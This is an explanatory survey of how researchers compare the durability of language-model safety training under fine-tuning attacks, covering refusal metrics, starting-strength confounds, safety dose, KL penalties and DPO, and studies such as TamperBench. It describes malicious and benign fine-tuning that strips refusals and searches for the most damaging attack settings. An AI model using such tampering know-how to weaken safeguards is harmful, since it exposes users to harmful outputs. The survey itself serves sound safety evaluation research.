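# Controlling for starting safety strength and weight drift when comparing how durable safety training is

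## What does it mean for one model's safety training to be more durable than another's?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. Its durability is how much of this behaviour remains after a stated amount of further training, or after some other change to the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine what the model computes). Researchers began studying durability because the behaviour turned out to be easy to remove, and they have since proposed dozens of ways to make it last. They usually compare two methods by training a model with each, putting both models through the same further training, and checking which one still refuses harmful requests.

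The two models often differ in more than their safety training method before the further training begins. One may have seen more safety data, refused more from the start, or moved further from its original weights. Any of these differences might make its safety training last longer, and then the comparison is weak evidence about the method.

### From base model to safety-trained model

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse certain ones. Later training stages turn it into an assistant and usually include safety training, which commonly takes three forms.

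Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with reference answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more likely. For a harmful prompt, the reference answer is a refusal or a safe explanation.

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used version, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. In a safety pair, the better answer is safe and the worse one is harmful.

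In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward model (a second network, typically fitted to human judgements) scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most set-ups add a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from the starting model's output probabilities. DPO learns directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model (*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, 2025).

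### Measuring how safe a model is

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the fraction of test requests that the model declines. This rate depends on what counts as declining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) counts an answer as a refusal if its first 300 characters contain any of ten stock phrases, such as "I cannot". This method agreed with WildGuard, a classifier that does not rely on fixed phrases, on 97–99% of answers.

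A model that refused every request would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless, so researchers also measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, often ones that resemble harmful requests. One rate can change without the other. *FalseReject* (2025) introduced a dataset for reducing over-refusal and reported that models trained on it were at least as resistant to manipulative prompts as before.

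An answer can also fail to refuse and still contain nothing of use to a criminal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a score around this point. A second language model acts as judge. It records whether the answer is a refusal (1 or 0), then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5 and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

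score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

so any refusal gets 0. An answer that complies, with ratings of 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. Souly and colleagues compared several automatic scorers with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, on a scale that only runs to 1; the StrongREJECT rubric was off by 0.01. (Their test answers came from prompts designed to trick models, where empty compliance is common, so the gap is probably smaller elsewhere.)

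The distinction matters for durability because further training can damage a model's general abilities as well as make it comply with harmful requests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 models with public weights and searched for the training settings that raised the StrongREJECT score most. When they didn't limit how much general ability a model could lose, one attack lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a general knowledge and reasoning exam from 59% to 18%. For their main results, they counted only attacks that lowered a model's exam score by at most a tenth.

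*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses the StrongREJECT judge but takes only the refusal field from its output. Its results are therefore refusal rates and are not comparable to StrongREJECT scores, even though both come from the same judge.

### What further training does to the safety behaviour

A fine-tuning attack is further training meant to make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. It works by the same mechanism as safety training but in the opposite direction, so each update makes compliance slightly more likely and refusal slightly less likely. The attack leaves most of the model's knowledge intact. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) points out that a few update steps can be enough to overcome ordinary refusal training.

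Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it to. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that training on common, harmless datasets also weakens refusal, though less than harmful data does. Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering, which aims at harmful behaviour, from accidental tampering, which is a side effect of adapting a model to a legitimate job.

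Training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety nearly as much as training on harmful data. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured attack success rate, the share of 100 harmful prompts for which a judge gave the model's answer the worst of five safety ratings. One model, built on Llama-2-7B, started at 0%. Its rate rose to 11% after training on school maths problems, to 32% or 52% after training on one of two general instruction datasets, and to 63% after training on deliberately harmful examples.

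A claim of durability has to specify the further training. CRL, a defence that Hossain and colleagues tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, lowered the average StrongREJECT score after benign training from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious training, the average was 0.85 with or without the defence. CRL is therefore somewhat durable against accidents, but apparently not against an attacker. Durability results need the same kind of label as burglar-resistant safes, which Qi and colleagues use as a comparison. One standard rating certifies that a safe will hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common tools.

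### The before-and-after experiment

In nearly every study in this field, researchers safety-train two or more models, measure how safe each one is, apply the same further training to all of them, then measure again and compare.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, ran this sequence to test an idea about why refusals fade. They suspected that a stock refusal phrase is easy to learn and easy to overwrite, and that answers tied to the particular request would last longer. They fine-tuned base models on several kinds of safe answer, recorded the share of harmful answers to a standard set of harmful prompts, continued with benign fine-tuning, and recorded the share again. These are their results in two of the settings for their own request-specific answers, which they call NEST, and for the alternative they label "Hard":

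| Setting and training answers | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NEST | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Hard | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 |
| BeaverTails data, NEST | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 |
| BeaverTails data, Hard | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 |

In the BeaverTails setting, NEST is more durable whether we compare the final level of harmful answers or how much that level rose. On Qwen2.5-7B, the NEST model ends up safer, but it also started safer and lost slightly more safety along the way, so it is more durable by the first measure and less durable by the second. Zhang and colleagues may well be right about stock phrases, but the Qwen2.5-7B results alone are not enough to tell.

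Lu and colleagues point out that a high final refusal rate can come from a high starting point, slow loss, or both. They therefore report erosion, which is the refusal rate before the further training minus the rate after it. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests before and 60% after, its erosion is 30 points. Erosion is one of several possible durability metrics, and it has its own distortions when the starting points differ.

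### Two models, one method

A hypothetical example shows how the comparison goes wrong. A researcher safety-trains two copies of the same base model with DPO, using 10,000 safety examples for one and 20,000 for the other and keeping everything else the same. Both copies then undergo the same fine-tuning attack. Afterward, the 10,000-example model refuses 30% of harmful requests and the 20,000-example model refuses 65%.

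The training method can't explain this gap, because both models were trained with the same one. But suppose the researcher had used DPO for the smaller set and a new technique for the larger one, and had gotten the same results. The researcher would very likely conclude that the new technique makes safety training more durable, and nothing in the results would contradict that.

Perin and colleagues produced a real example of this case while studying a different question. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B with DPO several times, changing only the number of examples. The models trained on 22,500 and 65,600 examples both started at a 0% attack success rate. After the same training on maths problems, the rate was 53% for the model with 22,500 examples and 15% for the model with 65,600.

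Perin and colleagues give 33% for the smaller dose in their running text, but elsewhere in the paper they report 47% for it and 11% for the larger dose. Two intermediate doses, 32,800 and 45,000 examples, finished at 32% and 36%, so the trend is not smooth. On another model, Mistral-7B, the larger dose did worse after maths training (22% against 12%), and one deliberate attack reversed the order on Llama-2-7B as well. More safety data does not reliably make safety training more durable, but it sometimes makes it much more durable, so a comparison of methods that ignores the amount of safety data could be off by a similarly large margin.

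Perin and colleagues' larger dataset also meant more training. They kept the number of passes and the batch size constant, so the model took roughly 1,540 optimizer steps on the larger set and about 530 on the smaller one. The extra training also raised the model's helpfulness from 1.36 to 2.08 on a five-point scale. It is therefore better to speak of a safety dose, which includes the examples, the passes over them, the optimizer steps and the learning rate.

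A gap in durability between two models can thus come from at least four places, and a study has to separate them before it can credit any one:

- the method, meaning the kind of training or the kind of safe answer, which is what most studies set out to compare;
- the safety dose;
- the starting safety strength, meaning how safe the model measures before anyone attacks it;
- chance, since the same attack run again with its data in a different order can give a different verdict.

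These overlap in practice. A larger dose of safety training often raises starting strength, though in the Llama-2-7B case it raised durability without visibly changing starting strength. Different methods also tend to be applied to different starting models. Zhang and colleagues applied SFT to base models and DPO to models that already had instruction training, which is how developers normally use them. Comparing their SFT and DPO results therefore also compares different starting models.

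Matching models on starting strength rules out one explanation for a difference in durability but can leave others. Lu and colleagues trained copies of a single partly trained model on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, then put all the copies through identical SFT and identical DPO on general preference data. After SFT, the copy trained on web text and the copy trained on safety-related text refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points for the web-text copy and 24.0 for the safety-text copy, averaged over three runs that varied little. One could attribute the difference to dose, since one copy had been trained on a good deal of text about safety, but a researcher who could test only the finished SFT models would have had no way to see that their earlier training differed.

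### Why developers need the right explanation

If a new technique lasts longer only because its inventors trained for longer, a developer can get the same benefit by giving the existing method more data. The new technique may also make the model less capable, which would not be worth accepting for a benefit that more training could provide. TAR, a defence designed to withstand tampering, lowered the worst StrongREJECT score that Hossain and colleagues could reach on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the defended model's exam score was about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

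Durable safety training matters more when a developer releases a model's weights, because the release can't be undone. A company that serves a model from its own computers can monitor requests, filter answers and control what customers use for fine-tuning. Once anyone can download the weights, any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves. Policymakers have begun to treat durable safeguards as a possible way of managing that risk, according to Qi and colleagues, who worry that flawed evaluations will create a false sense of security. A review of the field cited by Hossain and colleagues gives some support to this worry. According to the review, inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred.

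## How does a higher starting refusal rate distort the comparison?

A model that refuses more harmful requests before an attack will usually refuse more of them afterwards, even if the attack weakens every model equally. How badly this distorts a comparison depends on how researchers turn refusal rates into a durability score. The common scores rest on different assumptions about models with different starting refusal rates, and they can rank the same models differently.

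### Five durability metrics

Let R(t) be a model's refusal rate after t steps of further training. R(0) is the starting refusal rate, and R(T) is the rate after an attack of T steps.

| Metric | Formula | Two models are equally durable if they |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal after the attack | R(T) | finish at the same refusal rate |
| Erosion | R(0) − R(T) | lose the same number of points |
| Proportion retained | R(T) / R(0) | lose the same fraction of their starting rate |
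| Steps to a threshold c | the first t at which R(t) < c | fall below c at the same step |
| Area under the refusal curve | (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ R(t) dt | have the same average refusal rate during the attack |

Refusal rate after the attack, steps to a threshold and area under the curve don't adjust for the starting refusal rate, so a model can do well on all of them just by starting high. These measures are fine for a developer deciding which of two finished models is safer to release, but they are a poor way to compare training methods, because the developer could probably have raised the starting rate in other ways.

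Erosion adjusts for the starting refusal rate only by assuming that a drop of one percentage point means the same at any starting rate, so a fall from 99% to 89% counts the same as a fall from 15% to 5%. Proportion retained instead assumes that equally damaging attacks remove the same fraction of a model's initial refusals. The two assumptions conflict. If one model falls from 90% to 60% and another from 60% to 30%, their erosion is equal, but the first has kept 67% of its refusals and the second only 50%.

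Proportion retained also needs a correction when some refusals survive any attack. Hossain and colleagues measured a refusal rate of about 10% after malicious attacks on both the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3-8B. If f is the refusal rate that a very long attack would leave, the proportion of removable refusals still present is (R(T) − f) / (R(0) − f). For a model whose refusal rate falls from 60% to 20%, with f at 10%, the corrected proportion is 20% and the uncorrected one is 33%.

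### The same attack on three models

Suppose that every model has a hidden refusal strength z, and that its refusal rate is the logistic function of z:

R = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A model with z = 0 refuses half of all harmful requests. Each extra unit of z multiplies the odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) by e, or about 2.7. Since z has no upper limit and the refusal rate R can't exceed 100%, a given change in z moves R a lot when R is near 50% and very little when R is near 0% or 100%.

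Suppose that an attack lowers z by 3 in every model, which divides the odds of refusal by about 20. A model that starts at a 99% refusal rate has odds of 99 to 1, which fall to about 5 to 1, or 83%. A model that starts at 90% goes from 9 to 1 down to 0.45 to 1, or 31%, and one that starts at 60% ends at about 7%. Two of the metrics need the whole curve, so suppose also that the attack takes 300 steps and lowers z by 0.01 at each step.

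| | Starts at 99% | Starts at 90% | Starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal after the attack | 83% | 31% | 7% |
| Erosion (points) | 16 | 59 | 53 |
| Proportion retained | 84% | 34% | 12% |
| Steps until refusal is below 50% | 460 | 220 | 41 |
| Average refusal during the attack | 94% | 64% | 28% |
| Loss of hidden strength z | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The attack did the same thing to all three models, yet none of the five metrics shows a tie. On four of them the order simply follows the starting refusal rate. By erosion, the model that started at 99% is still the most durable by a wide margin, but the one that started at 60% now comes out slightly ahead of the one that started at 90%. (The 99% model would need 460 steps to fall below 50%, so a study that stopped at 300 could only report that it lasted longer than the attack.)

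Converting refusal rates back to z, using z = ln(R / (1 − R)), and comparing the losses removes the distortion in this example because the example assumes a logistic curve and an equal loss of z. Real attacks may not fit these assumptions. Fine-tuning on compliant answers lowers z faster in a model that still refuses than in one that already complies. In the simplest case, where training can change only z and the training loss is −ln(1 − R), the gradient with respect to z is R itself. A model that refuses 99% of requests then loses z about 1.65 times as fast, at first, as a model that refuses 60%. Measured by loss of z, the stronger model would look less durable, although both models follow the same rule.

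### Ceilings and floors

Refusal rates have both ceiling and floor effects. A ceiling effect occurs when models score so close to the top of a scale that it can't register differences between them. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom.

Because refusal rates can't fall below 0%, weak models look durable when measured by erosion. In the logistic example, a model that starts at 20% ends at about 1%. It loses nearly all its refusals, but its erosion is only 19 points, close to the 16 points of the model that started at 99% and far below the 59 points of the one that started at 90%. The same attack causes the most erosion when the fall is centred on 50%, as when a model drops from 82% to 18% and loses 64 points.

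The ceiling can also hide a difference in starting strength altogether. Refusal rates of 99% and 99.99% are about 4.6 units of z apart, but on a test of 100 prompts they differ by about one answer. After the attack in the example, the two models would refuse 83% and 99.8% of requests. A researcher who had seen both start at roughly 100% would probably conclude that the second model's training method was more durable.

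This may have happened in Perin and colleagues' dose experiment on Llama-2-7B, where both models started at a measured attack success rate of 0% and ended at 53% with the smaller dose and 15% with the larger. Under the logistic model, true starting rates of 0.3% and 0.05% could produce that gap with the same loss of z, and a test with 100 prompts would usually show 0% for both. The larger dose may therefore have made the model safer from the start rather than slower to lose its safety, and the published figures are compatible with either explanation.

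### What the area under the curve adds

Measurements taken only before and after an attack miss everything in between. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, point out that a model which stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both finish in the same state. They tested 11 models with public weights every 100 steps during attacks of 500 steps. At each test they computed a tamper resistance score,

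TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

and then took the area under it, which they call the tamper resistance integral:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

The reported integrals are all below 1, so they must also have been divided by T, which turns each integral into an average over the attack.

Safety here is 1 minus the model's accuracy on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, not a measure of refusal. The attacks are meant to restore such knowledge after a developer has removed it. Capability is the model's average accuracy on three general tests. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by capability at each step before averaging, because a model could otherwise score high by being safe early in the attack and capable late in it.

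Multiplying safety by capability greatly lowers the result for TAR, the tamper-resistant defence that did badly on TamperBench's general exam. Its average safety was 0.917 but its average capability was only 0.144, and its integral was the lowest of the 11 (0.145 in the table of results, 0.161 in the running text). The high safety figure is also suspect. WMDP-bio questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would be wrong 75% of the time and get a safety score of 0.75. A score of 0.917 suggests that the model often gave no valid answer, which would count as safe. Hossain and colleagues found that a TAR model gave no answer letter in 22% of its responses on their own exam.

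The integral still includes the starting level, though. If a model's safety stayed at 0.4 and its capability at 0.8 throughout the attack, its integral would be 0.32, the same as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's, even though it had no protection to lose and so had not resisted anything. Most of the 11 models had no tamper defence, and for them a high safety score may only mean that they had little knowledge of hazardous biology to begin with. Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.334 and the larger Qwen3 4B scored 0.284, but we can't tell from these averages alone whether the smaller model lost less or just started higher.

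Dahlgren and Muhamed found that the ranking of models was stable across four attacks, and they take this as evidence that the integral captures something intrinsic to each model. Differences in starting refusal rate would produce the same stability, because a model's starting rate doesn't depend on which attack follows. Starting rates may also have differed in their comparison of defended and undefended models, because the defended model was Llama 3 8B and the undefended one was Llama 3.1, a later release. The defended model was trained with LAT, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training, and had an integral of 0.321, against 0.316 for the undefended model. That gap of 0.005 is much smaller than the 0.022 by which the undefended model's integral changed when they halved the attack's batch size.

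### When a low starting score does not come from refusal

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues ranked models by how harmful their answers were after an attack, so their main results belong with the final-level metrics. They ran nine attacks on the 21 models: six kinds of malicious fine-tuning, two kinds of benign fine-tuning, and one method that alters the model's internal representation of the prompt but leaves the weights unchanged. They summarised each model by its worst StrongREJECT score across all attacks and its average across the malicious ones, using the most harmful settings their search found.

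Every model's worst harmfulness score was above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90. When models end with nearly the same score, how much their harmfulness rises depends almost entirely on their starting scores.

Mistral-7B is the clearest case. Before any attack, the instruction-trained version had a StrongREJECT score of 0.64, compared with 0.31 for its base model. After the attack, the instruction-trained version scored 0.90, a rise of 0.26, while the base model scored between 0.86 and 0.90, a rise of at least 0.55. Instruction training therefore made the model about twice as durable when measured by the rise, but no more durable or slightly less so when measured by the final score.

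Neither conclusion is sound, because the base model's low starting score had little to do with safety. Hossain and colleagues read ten of its answers to harmful prompts. Four were incoherent and only one was a refusal. After one of the fine-tuning attacks, nine of its ten answers addressed the prompt directly. The attack had apparently taught the model to answer questions, and StrongREJECT scored this improvement as a loss of safety. Hossain and colleagues therefore attribute the instruction-trained model's high final score partly to weaker safety at the start, rather than purely to susceptibility to tampering.

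Answer quality also complicates the comparison between base models and post-trained models, which have been through later training stages. Post-trained models generally ended up less harmful than their base models in the Qwen3 family, but more harmful in the Llama 3 family, most clearly at 1 billion parameters. A reader could conclude that Qwen's post-training protects against tampering and Llama's makes tampering easier.

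To find the cause, Hossain and colleagues looked separately at the parts of the StrongREJECT score. These are the averages for two of the parts over the malicious attacks:

| Model | Refusal rate | Specificity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 9% | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-4B, post-trained | 15% | 4.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 10% | 4.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 11% | 4.73 |
| Llama-3-1B, base | 20% | 4.33 |
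| Llama-3-1B, post-trained | 12% | 4.71 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 10% | 4.78 |
| Llama-3-8B, post-trained | 10% | 4.82 |

For Qwen3-4B, the overall score was 0.84 for the base model and 0.76 after post-training. Applying the StrongREJECT formula to the component averages suggests that extra refusals account for about two-thirds of this gap, and vaguer or less convincing answers for the rest. At 8 billion parameters, Qwen's advantage comes mostly from answer quality. The two Llama-3-8B models refused equally often, and the post-trained one was only slightly more harmful because its answers were a little better. Hossain and colleagues say answer quality likely explains the results for the whole Llama family. At 1 billion parameters, however, the post-trained model also refused less often than its base model, so answer quality can't fully explain the difference at that size.

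Differences in model size can distort the comparison in the same way. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter one, although the two refused at similar rates (12% and 10%). The smaller model scored lower because its answers were of lower quality. A study of durable refusal should therefore report the refusal rate alongside any composite harmfulness score, before and after the attack.

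### Forgetting curves

Psychologists faced the same measurement problem decades earlier, when they asked whether people forget well-learned material more slowly. In *Normal Forgetting of Verbal Lists as a Function of Their Degree of Learning*, Slamecka and McElree (1983) had people learn verbal material to one of two levels and tested them after delays of up to five days. The better-learned material stayed ahead by about the same amount at every delay. Judging forgetting by the amount lost, which is equivalent to comparing models by erosion, they concluded that the rate of forgetting does not depend on how well people learned the material.

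Loftus (1985), in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, objected with an example from physics. Two lumps of the same radioactive material, one of 20 units and one of 10, decay according to 20e^(−t) and 10e^(−t), with t in days. After one day the large lump has lost 12.6 units and the small one 6.3. Measured by units lost, the large lump decays twice as fast, but the process is the same in both. After 0.69 days the large lump has shrunk to 10 units, and from then on it decays exactly as the small lump did from the start.

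Loftus proposed measuring horizontally on the graph instead of vertically, by comparing how long each curve takes to fall from one chosen level to another. In a 1929 experiment, one group practised a list for 150% of the trials needed to learn it and another for 200%. Recall fell from 4.65 items to 2.05 in 3.0 days for the first group and 4.1 days for the second. By this measure, people forgot better-learned material more slowly. Loftus found the same pattern in four other studies, including one of Slamecka and McElree's own experiments.

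Wixted (1990), in *Analyzing the Empirical Course of Forgetting*, argued that the two sides were using "rate of forgetting" to mean different things. He distinguished four measures: the number of items lost per unit of time, the proportion lost per unit of time, the time taken to fall between two fixed levels, and the time taken to lose a fixed proportion. In one of his examples, recall follows 6e^(−0.5t) + 4 after more learning and 4e^(−0.5t) + 1 after less. The better-learned material loses items faster, takes longer to fall between any two levels that both curves cross, and loses the same proportion of its forgettable items per unit of time. These results are compatible, and agreement among all four measures would not have made the conclusion any stronger.

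Wixted's point also applies to safety training, where "more durable" has no definite meaning until a researcher says which quantity is being compared. Loftus's method is useful too, because it doesn't require knowing how refusal rate relates to hidden strength. In the logistic example, every model takes 125 steps to fall from 60% to 30%, whether it passes 60% at step 0, 179 or 419. The models would still tie if strongly refusing models lost z faster, provided that the speed of loss depended only on a model's current z.

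The method requires curves that cover the same range of refusal rates. After 300 steps, the model that started at 99% was still at 83%, so its curve did not overlap with that of the model that started at 60%. The attack would have to run for 544 steps to complete the comparison. Such a comparison is easier with models than with people because a researcher can save a copy of the model at any step and test it without affecting the rest of the run. Where the curves flatten out near their floor, a small error in the refusal rate still becomes a large error in the number of steps.

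Loftus also assumed that equal performance means an equal state of memory, which does not carry over well to comparisons between safety-training methods. He thought this assumption was probably false if one group learned by forming mental images and another by repetition, and models trained by different methods resemble those groups. For instance, the two SFT models that Lu and colleagues compared refused at nearly the same rate but eroded by different amounts under identical DPO. If two models' refusal rates take different numbers of steps to fall from 60% to 30%, a higher starting rate is unlikely to fully explain the difference, but the safety-training method is only one of the remaining possible explanations.

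Training steps are also a less reliable measure of time than days, because many training runs gradually reduce the learning rate, so later steps change the model less. A model that starts with a higher refusal rate falls to 60% later in such a run, when each step does less damage, and would appear to lose its refusals more slowly for that reason alone. Using the same constant learning rate for all the models avoids this.

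Psychologists have often tried to avoid the problem by making groups perform equally well at the start. Rivera-Lares, Baddeley and Della Sala (2024), in *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, warn that this can introduce a new confound. If one group needs longer exposure to reach the same level, its memories differ in age from the other group's when the test begins. Giving a weaker model extra safety training until its refusal rate matches a stronger model's creates a similar problem, because the two models have then received different amounts of safety training.

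## How do safety data, KL penalties and over-refusal change the starting point?

Safety-training methods differ in their safety dose and in the share of safety data in the training mixture. Methods that use a reference model also differ in beta, the weight on the KL penalty. Each of these three settings can change the model's refusal rate at the start of a later attack.

### The safety dose

The number of optimizer steps is examples × passes / batch size, and the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Most language model training uses Adam or a close variant, which rescales the gradients so that each step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. Ten times the learning rate can therefore move the weights about as far as ten times the steps, so a study that matches examples and passes but not learning rates has not matched how far training can move the weights.

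The share of safety data is harder to interpret, because raising it within a fixed total also reduces the amount of harmless data. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) kept the total at 2,000 prompts and varied the harmful share from 10% to 90%. Across that range, the number of harmful prompts rose from 200 to 1,800 and the number of harmless ones fell from 1,800 to 200. With reinforcement learning, a larger harmful share raised the starting point by making models safer, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests. With SFT and DPO, it made little difference to safety.

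The content of the examples also matters. *Beyond SFT* (2025) examined reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and found that the safety they gained from SFT depended heavily on the dataset. One dataset, STAR-1, worked better on a model derived from DeepSeek's, apparently because its answers resembled what such models already write. The same number of examples may therefore improve safety by different amounts, depending on the dataset and the model.

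### What beta controls

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the model writes, r is the reward and π_ref is the reference model. The KL term is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the model's own answers, so it grows as the model favours answers that the reference model would rarely give. A larger beta keeps the model closer to where it started, and a smaller one leaves more room to pursue reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Researchers sometimes speak of a "KL budget" that training spends.

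A case with only two possible answers shows what this does to the starting refusal rate. Suppose a refusal earns a reward of 1 and a harmful answer earns 0. Writing z for the log-odds of refusal, as before, the best solution is

z = z_ref + 1/β

If the reference model refuses half the time (z_ref = 0), a beta of 0.2 gives z = 5 and a refusal rate of 99.3%, while a beta of 0.1 gives z = 10 and a refusal rate above 99.99%. The two models look the same on a test of 100 prompts. After an attack that lowers z by 8, the model trained with a beta of 0.2 would refuse 5% of harmful requests and the model trained with a beta of 0.1 would refuse 88%, even though both were trained with the same method, data and reward.

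DPO also has a beta, but it sits in a different place. The loss is

L = −E[ ln σ( β · ( ln(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − ln(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ) ]

where y_w is the better answer in a pair, y_l is the worse one, and σ is the logistic function. There is no separate penalty to pay. Beta multiplies the gap that the loss is trying to widen, so with a small beta the gap must grow further before the loss stops falling.

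In the two-answer case, the expression inside the inner brackets is z − z_ref. If the refusal is labelled better in 90% of the pairs and the harmful answer in the other 10%, the loss is lowest at z = z_ref + 2.2/β. For a beta of 0.2, that is a shift of 11 units, compared with 5 under reinforcement learning. If the refusal is labelled better in every pair, which is close to how safety datasets look, the loss has no minimum and z can rise for as long as training lasts. The learning rate and the number of steps are then the main limits on the model.

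Even without this difference, the numbers would not be comparable. Doubling every reward in reinforcement learning has the same effect as halving beta, but DPO has no reward scale to double. The reinforcement-learning penalty applies to answers the model currently writes, while DPO compares probabilities only on the answers in its dataset. DPO also adds up log-probabilities over a whole answer, while many reinforcement-learning programs average the KL over its tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time). For a 200-token answer, the sum is 200 times the average.

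Plain SFT minimises −ln π(y|x) on the reference answers. This loss includes no reference model, so it doesn't penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) points out that DPO's safeguard can't simply be carried over, because it needs pairs of answers and ordinary SFT data has only one answer per prompt. Some researchers do add a reference model to SFT, usually to keep an already safe model safe during later fine-tuning. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) uses β for a third quantity, the weight on the KL term, and gives the ordinary loss a weight of 1 − β. The two terms count equally at β = 0.5, and the KL term counts nine times as much as the ordinary loss at β = 0.9.

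The reference model for the KL penalty is usually the model that enters the training stage, which has already had supervised fine-tuning, rather than the base model. A base model gives little probability to well-formed answers in an assistant's style, so a penalty for moving away from it would work against what supervised fine-tuning taught, including answering at all. Using the incoming model also starts the penalty at zero. The drawback for durability research is that beta, the penalty's weight, limits movement only during that stage, so two models trained with the same beta can end up at very different distances from the base model.

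Matching the KL itself would be better than matching beta, but it wouldn't ensure that the models had changed in the same way. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried a range of betas on a small model and confirmed that larger ones held it to a lower KL. The penalty limits how far a model moves, regardless of direction, so two models with equal KL may have changed quite differently, and perhaps only one of them moved toward refusing harmful requests.

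### Three training methods with matched compute

Kim and colleagues' comparison of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning is one of the more careful ones. Their reinforcement learning method, TARS, trains a model to reason about a request before answering it. They first gave Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct a short supervised warm-up on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. They then trained separate copies of the resulting model with SFT, DPO and TARS, using the same prompts and matching the total compute. They trained every method at five shares of harmful prompts, so that no method's results depended on a single favorable mixture.

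| | SFT | DPO | TARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per prompt | 8, from DeepSeek-R1 | 8, ranked into 4 pairs | 8, from the model itself |
| Passes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Batch size | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.000001 |
| KL coefficient | none | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A fourth method, reinforcement learning without reasoning, started from a slightly different model because it had its own warm-up with the reasoning removed.

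TARS gave the best combination of safety and willingness to answer harmless requests. Kim and colleagues measured safety by how often a model resisted prompts that attackers had optimised to trick it. In one such attack, a second model repeatedly rewords a harmful request. With an even mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, and counting only answers whose reasoning was properly formatted, the TARS model resisted this attack 94% of the time and the SFT model 73%. So models with the same prompts and compute differed by 21 percentage points before anyone tried to fine-tune the safety away.

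Kim and colleagues ran extra supervised training to check whether bad settings explained SFT's results. In one set of runs, they generated 16 answers per prompt, kept the eight that scored highest on the reward TARS used, and trained at learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0003. In another run, they reused the harmful prompts from the warm-up and doubled the training to six passes, at a learning rate of 0.0001. None of these models became very safe. Kim and colleagues concluded that the learning rate mattered more to SFT than better answers or more compute.

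This is evidence against the idea that SFT only needed more training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because the six-pass run also changed the prompts and used a lower learning rate than the main SFT run. All the supervised comparison runs had learning rates at least 100 times as high as TARS's. The two values that Kim and colleagues tried differed by only a factor of three, which is a narrow range for detecting the effect of learning rate if it is what matters most.

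Their warm-up experiments support the same conclusion. When they trained the warm-up for six passes at a learning rate of 0.0001, instead of three at 0.00003, the later reinforcement learning produced a worse and narrower range of models. The heavier warm-up made the model's answers less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to select from. More supervised training early can therefore lower the starting point that a later stage reaches.

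Kim and colleagues compared the models' resistance to trick prompts, which is a form of starting safety strength. They did not fine-tune the finished models to see which kept that resistance, so the comparison does not measure durability.

### A looser penalty and safety that lasts

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) did run that second stage in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. They modified GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores several answers to each prompt and reinforces the ones that beat the group's average. Ordinary training raises the current model's average reward. Their version, FRPO, tries to raise the lowest average reward that any model within a fixed KL divergence of the current one could have. They reason that later fine-tuning will move the model to an unknown point within that range.

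This worst case has a convenient solution. FRPO maximises

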